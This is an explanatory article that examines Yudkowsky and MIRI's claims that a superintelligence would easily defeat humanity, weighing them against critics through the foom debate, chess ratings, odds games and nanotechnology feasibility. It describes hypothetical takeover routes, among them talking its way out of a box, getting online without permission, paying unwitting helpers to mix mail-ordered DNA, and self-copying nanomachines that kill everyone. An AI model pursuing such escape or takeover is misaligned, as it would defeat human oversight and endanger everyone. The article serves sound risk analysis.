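# Yudkowsky and MIRI on why a superintelligence would easily overpower humanity

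## What Yudkowsky and MIRI claim, and how the claim developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that machines far more intelligent than humans could take control of the world. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nate Soares is MIRI's president and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

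MIRI's 2025 introduction, *The Problem*, defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to be able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want.

The case for alarm combines three claims that people often conflate. The first is that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The second is that it would have reason to, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. The third is that its makers could not reliably prevent this, because they train AI systems without being able to set or read the goals inside them. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. On the first claim, Yudkowsky and MIRI hold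 that if a superintelligence came into conflict with humanity, for whatever reason, it would win easily.

### The argument in the 2022 list

Yudkowsky packed the reasoning into the first three items of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long numbered list from June 2022.

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that ability does not stop at the human level. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. He also argues that one yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty ideal observations could pick one hypothesis out of about a million equally likely ones. Human scientists need far more data than that, which leaves a lot of room for a reasoner to learn more from the same evidence.

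It is hard to dispute that AI can surpass human ability, but it is less clear that AI passes through the human range quickly, and Go may be an unusually favorable example. *The Problem* asserts that AI vastly outperforms any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the discussion under the text on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that this looked false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, where AI had been competent for years without far surpassing people. A defender of the text conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic".

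Yudkowsky next claims that a mind with high enough cognitive powers, given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" on the world, would not find it difficult to reach overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. An internet connection would count as such a channel. An AI that runs on human power stations and human-made chips needs people alive, and people can cut its power. An AI that can build its own replacements for them has neither problem. Yudkowsky usually illustrates the claim with an AI that orders DNA by mail and ends up with nanotechnology. The example is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not a prediction of what it would do. As worded, the claim is nearly true by definition, since any AI that failed could be said to have lacked high enough powers. It has content only when combined with the further belief that AI developers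 are on course to reach the required level.

This leads Yudkowsky to argue that humanity must align AI correctly on the "first critical try". Engineers usually learn by failing, and he grants that people can learn plenty from weak AIs. But in his view, a misaligned AI above some level of ability would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. An AI might cross that threshold if it could build a nanotechnological system its makers had asked for, get online without permission and pay someone to help, build something smarter than itself on hacked machines, or manipulate the people it talks to like machinery. He thinks humanity would find working methods within a century if it could jump back four years after each failure.

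All of this depends on the AI winning easily. If a misaligned AI at the threshold usually lost, it might still do terrible damage, but people would shut it down, work out what had gone wrong and build the next one differently. The first try is decisive only if humanity would almost certainly lose and no one would be left to try again.

### Four claims inside "easily overpower"

How much has to be true, then? The phrase covers at least four claims, each demanding more than the one before:

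1. **It could win.** Some route leads from software to control of the world, and a superintelligence would have a real chance of taking it.
2. **It would almost certainly win.** Human numbers, preparation and luck would rarely change the result.
3. **It would win fast.** The conflict would be over before people could organise a response.
4. **The first such AI would win alone.** It would need no allies, and no rival AI would be strong enough to stop it.

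A real chance of losing to a superintelligence is already a strong reason not to build one, but the argument about the first critical try requires losing to be nearly certain. A fast campaign would make losing more certain, since a slow one gives people time to notice and react. The absence of rivals would too, since other AIs might side with humans or at least get in the way. In *The Problem*, MIRI openly predicts that a superintelligence would "very quickly accumulate a decisive strategic advantage", a lead in power large enough to defeat all rivals and keep control afterwards. The claim that a superintelligence would win alone has the longest history and has changed the most.

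### Seed AI and the boxed AI

The oldest part of the argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Yudkowsky, opens with this passage. Yudkowsky's early writing turned the idea into a research programme around "seed AI", a program that starts with modest abilities and rewrites itself into something much more capable. The general process, in which AI improves AI and each gain in ability speeds the next, is called recursive self-improvement.

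A natural reply was to keep the machine sealed off, able only to exchange text with its programmers. Yudkowsky answered that people are not secure either, and that a mind well above the human level could talk its way out. As a rough test, he set up role-plays called the AI-box experiments, in which he played the AI and a sceptic played the gatekeeper. He ran the first with Nathan Russell in March 2002 and the second with David McFadzean that July, promising Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in. Both let it out. Yudkowsky (2002), writing on a mailing list, refused to release the conversations because he thought readers would tell themselves that they would not have been convinced. According to the encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment*, he later played three more games and lost two.

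The role-plays suggest that a text link to one person may be a sufficient "channel of causal influence". They are weak evidence, because five games with secret transcripts don't show much about how a trained operator would act with the world at risk. However, the AI was played by a human, not a superintelligence. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### The debate with Robin Hanson

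In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI could race ahead of the rest of the world, a scenario that became known as "foom". The mathematician Olle Häggström, summarizing the scenario (Haggstrom 2013), put the time from first takeoff to world-beating AI at "perhaps weeks or even hours".

In the posts, which MIRI later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky explains why he expects a break with history. Natural selection built brains, and brains built science, but neither process did much to redesign itself. The inventors of writing and computers still had to think with the brains they inherited. An AI that can rewrite its own code has no such fixed part, so each improvement also makes it better at improving itself. On this view, past growth rates come from a world without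 that feedback.

Hanson replied with a hypothetical company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to make better tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He granted that the potential gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, but he asked what could convince anyone that UberTool had even that chance. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 how computers could speed up the making of better computer tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding within a few years and displaced nobody. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He argued that a lone project, human or artificial, cannot replace that community and so will not advance faster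 than it does.

Hanson also objected to the size of the leap. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, measured by something like economic output, and he understood Yudkowsky to be saying that this could happen in about a week. He argued that many factors in any economy reinforce one another, but the economy as a whole normally grows at a steady exponential rate because diminishing returns weaken the feedback.

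Yudkowsky rejected the one-week timescale. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. He wrote that a takeoff lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before. His answer makes the AI's victory depend on secrecy as well as intelligence.

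Yudkowsky and Hanson made no progress on their disagreement about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought the visible flaws in human thinking showed how much an AI could gain just by fixing them. Hanson said that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone how to build a car.

When he debated Hanson again, live, in 2011, Yudkowsky still pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", with a small team using a few deep insights to set off an intelligence explosion. Events have matched Hanson's view on that point, as several large companies are building the leading systems in parallel, using enormous quantities of data and hardware. It remains unclear whether the improvement loop will let one system get far ahead of the others once AI does most of the research.

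### How strong is the loop?

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to state the dispute in a form that evidence could decide. He focused on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement an AI can obtain by using its existing improvements to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about. Similarly, one unit of improvement produces *k* more, those produce *k*² more, and the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …. If *k* is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.5 at most doubles the original gain. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

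Yudkowsky described a different future for each range of *k*. If *k* is below 1, the intelligence explosion fizzles, and millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one would. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which is roughly the view he ascribed to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 and returns come quickly, the first system to sustain the loop gets far ahead of everyone else. His main evidence for the explosive case was that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. This evidence is about natural selection and applies to AI engineering only by analogy.

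The pile also shows why *k* alone does not determine how fast the reaction grows. The physicist Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines a neglected quantity, the time needed for one trip around the loop. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time rapidly approaches zero, which makes such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models implied. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no such end point. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require infinite growth, though it does require short trips around the loop. An AI that had to wait for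 a new chip factory could not make them, so the AI in the 2013 scenario starts by rewriting its software and buying or stealing computing power.

### Less weight on self-improvement

Sudden change remained central to the claim for years. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* excerpts MIRI's conversations of late 2021, in which Yudkowsky expected a phase transition around human-level AGI, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected continuous progress. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

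By the 2022 list, though, self-improvement had become one route to danger among several. *The Problem*, which MIRI published on its website in February 2025 and reposted on LessWrong that August, still warns about feedback loops but says that AI routinely beats people in narrow domains without them. Its central image is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week, and would win for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. MIRI concedes that experiments take time, so technology would not advance ten thousand times faster. It expects careful planning, simulation and very small machinery to reduce the delay, but doesn't estimate how much faster technology would advance.

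Critics on LessWrong thought the text still relied on a fast takeoff. If AIs of about human ability exist for several years first, they will already be at work, possibly on defence, when a superintelligence arrives. One commenter estimated that a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

Yudkowsky replied with an analogy about a city that raises a dragon. The city has to train the dragon correctly before it can defeat the army, whether it matures in a day or a decade, and having a hundred dragons with a hundred owners does not remove the problem. This is a serious answer about the first critical try, but it is not evidence about who would win, because it assumes a dragon that can burn the city. It also does not require the first dragon to win alone.

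*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, covers a contest between humanity and a superintelligence in a chapter called "We'd Lose". The chapter's online companion, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the questions the chapter answers, including whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

In all these versions, Yudkowsky holds that intelligence produces technology, so a large enough lead in intelligence becomes a lead in technology. The later versions drop the small team in the basement and rely much less on a single program rewriting itself. This change makes it easier to defend the claim that a superintelligence could win, because the claim no longer depends on the value of *k*. It also removes the main reason for thinking that the first superintelligence would face no rivals.

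## The chess argument: predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Another argument from Yudkowsky and MIRI doesn't depend on a self-improvement loop or any particular plan of attack. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI imagines a match against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. You couldn't predict its moves unless you were at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but you could easily predict that it would win. MIRI thinks the same is true of an AI acting in the real world, and that as the AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict while its success in achieving its goals becomes easier to predict.

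### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

The argument goes back to two essays from October 2008 in which Yudkowsky used the former world champion Garry Kasparov as his example. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster. He answers that the belief is about how a game between them would end, so a loss or a draw for Kasparov would count against it. The belief can't be about moves, because Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart and would guess, for either man, whatever move looked best to himself.

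He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there.

One commenter found nothing strange in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. People can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without being able to say when the heating will switch on. The commenter thought people trust Kasparov to win because his record shows he can beat ordinary masters. No such record exists for a superintelligence fighting humanity.

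### Why a surprising move is bad news

MIRI argues that we can be surer of who will win a chess game than of which moves will be played, because a strong player knows more of the moves' consequences than a weak one. The rules fix those consequences, but no player can work them all out. When the strong player makes a move that looks odd, the weak player learns that the position contained something they had missed.

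*Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky's other essay, illustrates this with an imaginary machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would give to Kasparov's next move. On any one turn, his forecast is the same for Kasparov and the machine, but he expects the machine to play much worse because it will sometimes make a terrible move.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, repeats the thought experiment with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and RandomBlue, a counterpart that picks its moves at random. Suppose you expect move *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*. Deep Blue calculated that *z* gave it a better chance of winning than *x*, so *z* is probably stronger than you thought, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays *z*, the move was random, so you were probably right that *z*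 was weak, and you should expect to win sooner.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the first half of the argument into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could always predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction, so a person might still predict some decisions, just as a beginner can often guess that Stockfish will recapture a queen.

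### AlphaGo and the machine that was superhuman with bugs

In March 2016 Yudkowsky applied the idea to a live match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. Professional commentators had thought some of AlphaGo's moves were mistakes and had called positions even, or good for Lee, in games that AlphaGo went on to win. Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that the games had never been close. AlphaGo was maximizing its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it had no reason to build the visible lead that people look for. He advised readers to assume that when a move by AlphaGo looks inferior to them, they have misjudged it.

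Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after making some moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written. He called the program "superhuman with bugs". He wrote that the "Kasparov Window", in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still understand and exploit its flaws, might be wider than he had thought. He also said that MIRI had not thought through this scenario in much detail.

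This concession matters for the argument about the first critical try. Stockfish 17 builds on decades of improvement, and nobody expects a human to beat it. The first AI able to attempt a takeover might be more like AlphaGo in 2016, which was strong enough to win most games but still capable of blundering and losing one.

### What a rating gap means

Chess has a standard measure of how safe such predictions are. Elo ratings estimate playing strength from results, and *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* stresses that only the difference between two ratings means anything. If the weaker player is *D* points behind, then

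expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player 200 points behind should score about 24%, one 400 points behind about 9%, and one 800 points behind about 1%. The last of these is roughly the gap between Stockfish and the best human rating ever recorded.

The blogger titotal, an amateur chess player rated about 1100, calculated the chance of beating Stockfish 14, which was rated about 3549. Under the Elo formula, that gap of roughly 2,450 points gives an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million (10^(2450/400) ≈ 1.3 million). Nobody has tested the formula on a gap that large, and titotal guessed that the real chance was even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

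So it is reasonable to be nearly certain who will win without knowing any of the moves. A beginner is no safer for being unable to name the move that will beat them. This is a reply to critics who demand to hear exactly how an AI would defeat humanity and are reassured when they don't get a good answer.

But the argument doesn't show that an AI would outmatch humanity as Stockfish outmatches titotal. That comparison holds only if skill at the tasks people use to measure AI carries over to a struggle for control of the world, the starting position doesn't favor humans too heavily, and skill counts for more than luck. Chess players can test the condition about the starting position directly.

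### Odds chess

A strong chess player can make a game against a weaker one more even by starting without some pieces, which is called playing at odds. titotal played Stockfish 14 this way on the website Lichess, at the site's highest computer level, with one second of calculation per move.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity, since each equal trade makes an extra queen count for more. With Stockfish missing both bishops, titotal won about half the games. Winning was much harder when Stockfish was missing only a rook. In those games, titotal lost about 20 times before getting a draw and played about 30 more games before the first win. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

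One missing piece accounts for the whole change from 1 in 1.3 million to 90%, which is about 2,800 points by the Elo formula. titotal concluded that intelligence matters a lot but that a large enough difference in resources can outweigh it, especially if people catch a rogue AI early.

The outcome depends on the program, though. Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who also plays well. A human master giving odds would set problems that a weak player would get wrong, but Stockfish makes no special effort to do this. A superintelligence that had studied people would presumably exploit their weaknesses.

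Developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have since built something closer to that. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training its neural networks on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human play. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the resulting bots on home computers, has reported their results in a forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025), and in two posts on the project's blog, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026). The table gives some of the scores. Time is per player, with the seconds added after each move.

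| Leela plays without | Human side | Time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Alexei Sarana, 2025 | 3 min + 1 s | Won 12.5–0.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Club players to international masters, 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
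| A queen | International master Levy Rozman, 2025 | 5 min + 3 s | Lost 3–2 |
| A queen, against a missing knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | Lost 20–14 |

Before these networks, the best engine result against grandmasters at knight odds and Lenderman's time control was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. The queen-for-knight result came from an open challenge that offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize after losing on his first day. Another survey, which Kaufman relayed, found that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even against the queen-odds bot when the bot played white and 2607 when it played black, while titotal's rating was about 1200.

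A human with an extra queen can beat a superhuman player, but how large an advantage the human needs depends heavily on how well the machine exploits human error. It also depends on how well the human uses the advantage. As a child, titotal often lost to a strong father despite starting a queen up, because beginners soon give the material back. Leela played most games of the 2025 Jerusalem tournament without a rook, and the Leela Chess Zero project reported that nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%.

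Having more time to think helps the human side a great deal. Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in the blitz games at rook odds but only about 2321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes and Leela still moved at blitz speed. A conflict with an AI that unfolded over years would be more like the slow game, while humanity's initial advantages would be worth much less if the conflict ended in days. The chess results can't show how large those advantages are.

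### Beyond the chessboard

Even Stockfish misjudges some positions. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defenses. A human sees at once that it is a draw, because Black can keep moving the king back and forth forever. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close to the limit of fifty moves without progress, which ends the game.

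This shows that a machine can be superhuman overall and still fail where a beginner would not. The weakness does little to help the beginner, who has to reach such a position before losing. A commenter explained that Stockfish's developers accept changes only if they do well in games the program plays against itself, and detecting these blocked positions has not made it enough stronger to justify the added complexity. The post's author concludes that an AI could likewise take over the world while remaining worse than people at some tasks. That seems right, but Stockfish's developers know which flaws rarely matter because they can run huge numbers of test games. An AI can't practice taking over the real world this way, so it may not know which of its blind spots would be fatal.

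Chess also differs from the world because both players see every piece, the rules never change, and nothing off the board affects the result. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says that a novice who can't predict a chess program's moves can still be sure it won't reach out and knock over the board. Success at chess is therefore weak evidence that a system can act with missing information, persuade people, or run factories.

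Yudkowsky thinks this difference favors the smarter side. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the game can force a draw, so superhuman play is impossible. Go leaves room for moves that professionals don't understand, and the real world should leave far more, because people know only some of its rules. In his AlphaGo commentary, Yudkowsky imagines someone in the 11th century who comes across the design of an air conditioner while looking for ways to cool a house. They would throw it away because they don't know how pressure and heat are related. People facing a superintelligence might similarly fail to recognize a winning plan even if they saw it in full.

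This is a good reason to think that an open world has a higher ceiling for skill than chess does, but it doesn't show that a given AI could get near that ceiling. AlphaZero could learn through self-play because it was given the rules of the game, whereas people had to find the relation between pressure and heat by experiment. An open world also gives the weaker side unforeseen options. People can cut the power or bring in other AIs, which the rules forbid in a game against Stockfish.

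### Chaos and luck

In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow so quickly that no one, however intelligent, can predict what will happen beyond a certain point. AI Impacts, a research group, works this out for pinball, where each bounce off a disk multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Better thinking can't prevent this because no one can measure the ball's starting position more finely than the width of an atom.

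AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues against stories in which a boxed AI says one sentence to its operator and sets off a long chain of events that ends in the AI's victory. Some link in the chain would almost certainly be too chaotic to predict. It also gives a reason to doubt that an AI could manipulate people by simulating their brains, which is that some activity in neurons becomes unpredictable in under a second. That would weaken the most extreme claims about an AI talking its way out of a box, though human con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains.

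The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman take the objection further. They argue that extra intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where even the best planner has to rely on rules of thumb, so humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds their conclusion unlikely, because leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It concludes that chaos makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

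Luck matters more to MIRI's case than that suggests, because the case depends on the AI winning almost every time. Chess has no chance events, and a rating gap of 800 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about 1%. If chance events in the real world cut the AI's effective lead to 400 points, humanity's expected score would rise to about 9%, which is still terrible but isn't near-certain defeat.

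Chaos mostly defeats plans that are fully fixed at the start, so an AI could limit the damage from bad luck by adjusting its plan as it went. Yudkowsky's friend, for example, can reach the airport without foreseeing every traffic light. But an AI that keeps adjusting its plan has to keep observing and acting, which gives people more chances to notice what it is doing.

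## The mail-order DNA scenario and the case for nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's best-known example of an AI victory, people would notice very little. An AI orders DNA over the internet, one person mixes the products without knowing what they are for, and machines too small to see then overpower humanity.

### Two versions of the scenario

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky supposes that an AI has learned to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and pays or tricks someone into combining what the laboratories send. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from the AI. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning atomically precise machines that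 can copy themselves. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week.

The AI gains "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the world on a large scale without waiting for people. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human, so it does more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Molecular machines suit such a mind because they work very quickly and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts.

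The 2022 version, in *AGI Ruin*, keeps the mailed DNA and the unwitting helper but drops the one-week estimate and describes the ending in more detail. The first crude factory leads to "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines made of diamond-like material that run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky has said that a pandemic could not replace them in his argument, because until an AI can manufacture what it needs without people, it has no reason to kill those who keep its computers running.

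Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound because he thinks existing calculations show that such machines are possible and that a superintelligence would find something at least as good. If people blocked one step, it would look for another route. This is a fair answer to anyone who finds a flaw in one step and concludes that humanity is safe. But a lower bound has to rest on something a superintelligence could definitely do. If nobody knows whether it could get from mail-order proteins to self-copying diamond machines, the scenario is a guess about its abilities rather than a lower bound. MIRI says its wider case doesn't need nanotechnology, but it expects a superintelligence to develop something at least as powerful.

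### The physical argument

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of MIRI's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that molecular factories already exist. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimeter wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes read genetic instructions and link amino acids into whatever protein the instructions specify. Some proteins help assemble other materials, such as bone and wood.

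MIRI then argues that engineers should be able to do much better than cells, because evolution is a poor design process. A new feature begins as a copying error, or mutation, and usually spreads only if it helps right away. If a mutation raises reproductive success by a small fraction *s* in a population of *N*, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*, and the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 therefore has only a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and would take about 768 generations.

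Features that need several changes at once are even harder for evolution to produce. If five genes help only in combination and each occurs in a tenth of the population, just one organism in 100,000 has all five. This is why the giraffe has a nerve about fifteen feet long that runs from its brain down the neck, around the aorta and back up to the throat. An engineer would move the nerve, but evolution would need several simultaneous changes that are useless separately.

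Evolution also works with a weak material, protein. The forces that keep a protein folded are at least ten times, and perhaps hundreds of times, weaker than the bonds in diamond. MIRI thinks this weakness helped evolution, because a random change to a loosely folded protein often produces another protein that works, while a random change to a rigid structure usually ruins it. A designer who can plan many changes together doesn't need a material that tolerates random ones.

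*Nanosystems* (1992), by the engineer Eric Drexler, is the classic attempt to work out what a designer could build instead. It explores mechanosynthesis, the building of structures by mechanically moving atoms or small molecules into place. One of Drexler's designs is a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. He calculated that tiny factories using mechanosynthesis could double in number every hour. He chose designs that were easy to analyze over ones that would perform best, which is why his computers consist of sliding diamond rods.

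Drexler's claims are narrower than the popular versions. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he considers "atom by atom" construction a technically inaccurate description of his idea, and his proposal doesn't include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas took a similar approach to the red blood cell in 1998. His artificial cell is a pressure vessel of diamond or corundum, one micron across. He calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and designed it to hold 1,000, leaving a hundredfold safety margin. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as natural red blood cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours. MIRI accepts that this exact design might not work, but uses the figure to show how far biology is from the physical limits.

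Freitas also calculated that machines living on air and sunlight could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days. The If Anyone Builds It supplement concedes that this is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because some assumptions make the process too slow and others too fast.

These figures describe finished machines and don't show how to make the first one. MIRI proposes starting with ribosomes, which make proteins. Those proteins could build more precise tools, and the tools could then work with stronger materials. MIRI calls this almost certainly possible and guesses that a superintelligence could do it, because the problem seems to require mostly thinking.

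### The dispute over protein bonds

For about fifteen years, Yudkowsky made the point about weak materials by saying that van der Waals forces, which he compared to static cling, hold proteins together "rather than covalent bonds", the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. This annoyed people who knew chemistry. In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the claim is false. Covalent bonds link the amino acids in every protein chain. Hydrogen bonds and other weaker forces do much to keep the chain folded, but many proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the fold.

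Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking about the weakest link. Steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape, so the strength of the steel doesn't explain why flesh is easier to cut than diamond. He acknowledged that the explanation doesn't work for bone, whose individual bonds are about as strong as those in diamond. Bone is weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines. Commenters added that diamond is brittle, so a sudden blow may break it more easily than bone, which Yudkowsky said he hadn't expected.

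Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have retracted the original wording, but a footnote in the If Anyone Builds It supplement more accurately describes proteins as having "covalently linked backbones" that fold up because of much weaker forces. By November 2023 he had also mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the old term made people worry about the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices mechanically. titotal pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds too.

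The corrected chemistry still allows designed machines much tougher than cells. But weak bonds are also useful, because they let an enzyme hold a molecule loosely, help it react and then release it. A tool that can grip only with strong bonds has trouble letting go, which is one of the problems people ran into when they tried to work out how to build with diamond.

### Ten months with diamond

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, traced what had happened to the research. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" was Yudkowsky's own, and its first appearance online seems to have been a tweet from September 2021. The research behind it was real, though. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to be assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030.

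Nearly all of its work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, the tool can't hold the carbon by friction, as a hand holds a brick, so it has to form a chemical bond with the carbon and then break it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then ripping it away. The simulated tool easily bonded the carbon to the surface, but pulling the tool away tended to remove the carbon too, because that took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked reliably. titotal found that surprising but didn't know enough about the method to judge it.

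The simulations also showed that two of these tools would fuse if their tips touched, and that a tip could be ruined by picking up hydrogen from a neighboring tool. These problems wouldn't matter much in a single demonstration, but a factory would need huge numbers of tools working side by side.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team that joined the project. He had earlier called even the plan's most basic reaction "practically near-impossible". His team started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few blurry images of its surface. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon and had more success, including a tiny switch that a microscope tip could flip by mechanical force.

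One small team's failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with many laboratories, but the cause of the failure is more informative. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often restore it by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. titotal thinks outsiders could hardly have predicted this sort of problem. A superintelligence that had read everything microscopists have written might have predicted this one, but probably not every such problem in a field where nobody has yet built anything.

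Moriarty told titotal that nobody had used these microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal estimated that at the current pace nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they ever arrived. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would exist by 2010.

### Physically possible and buildable soon

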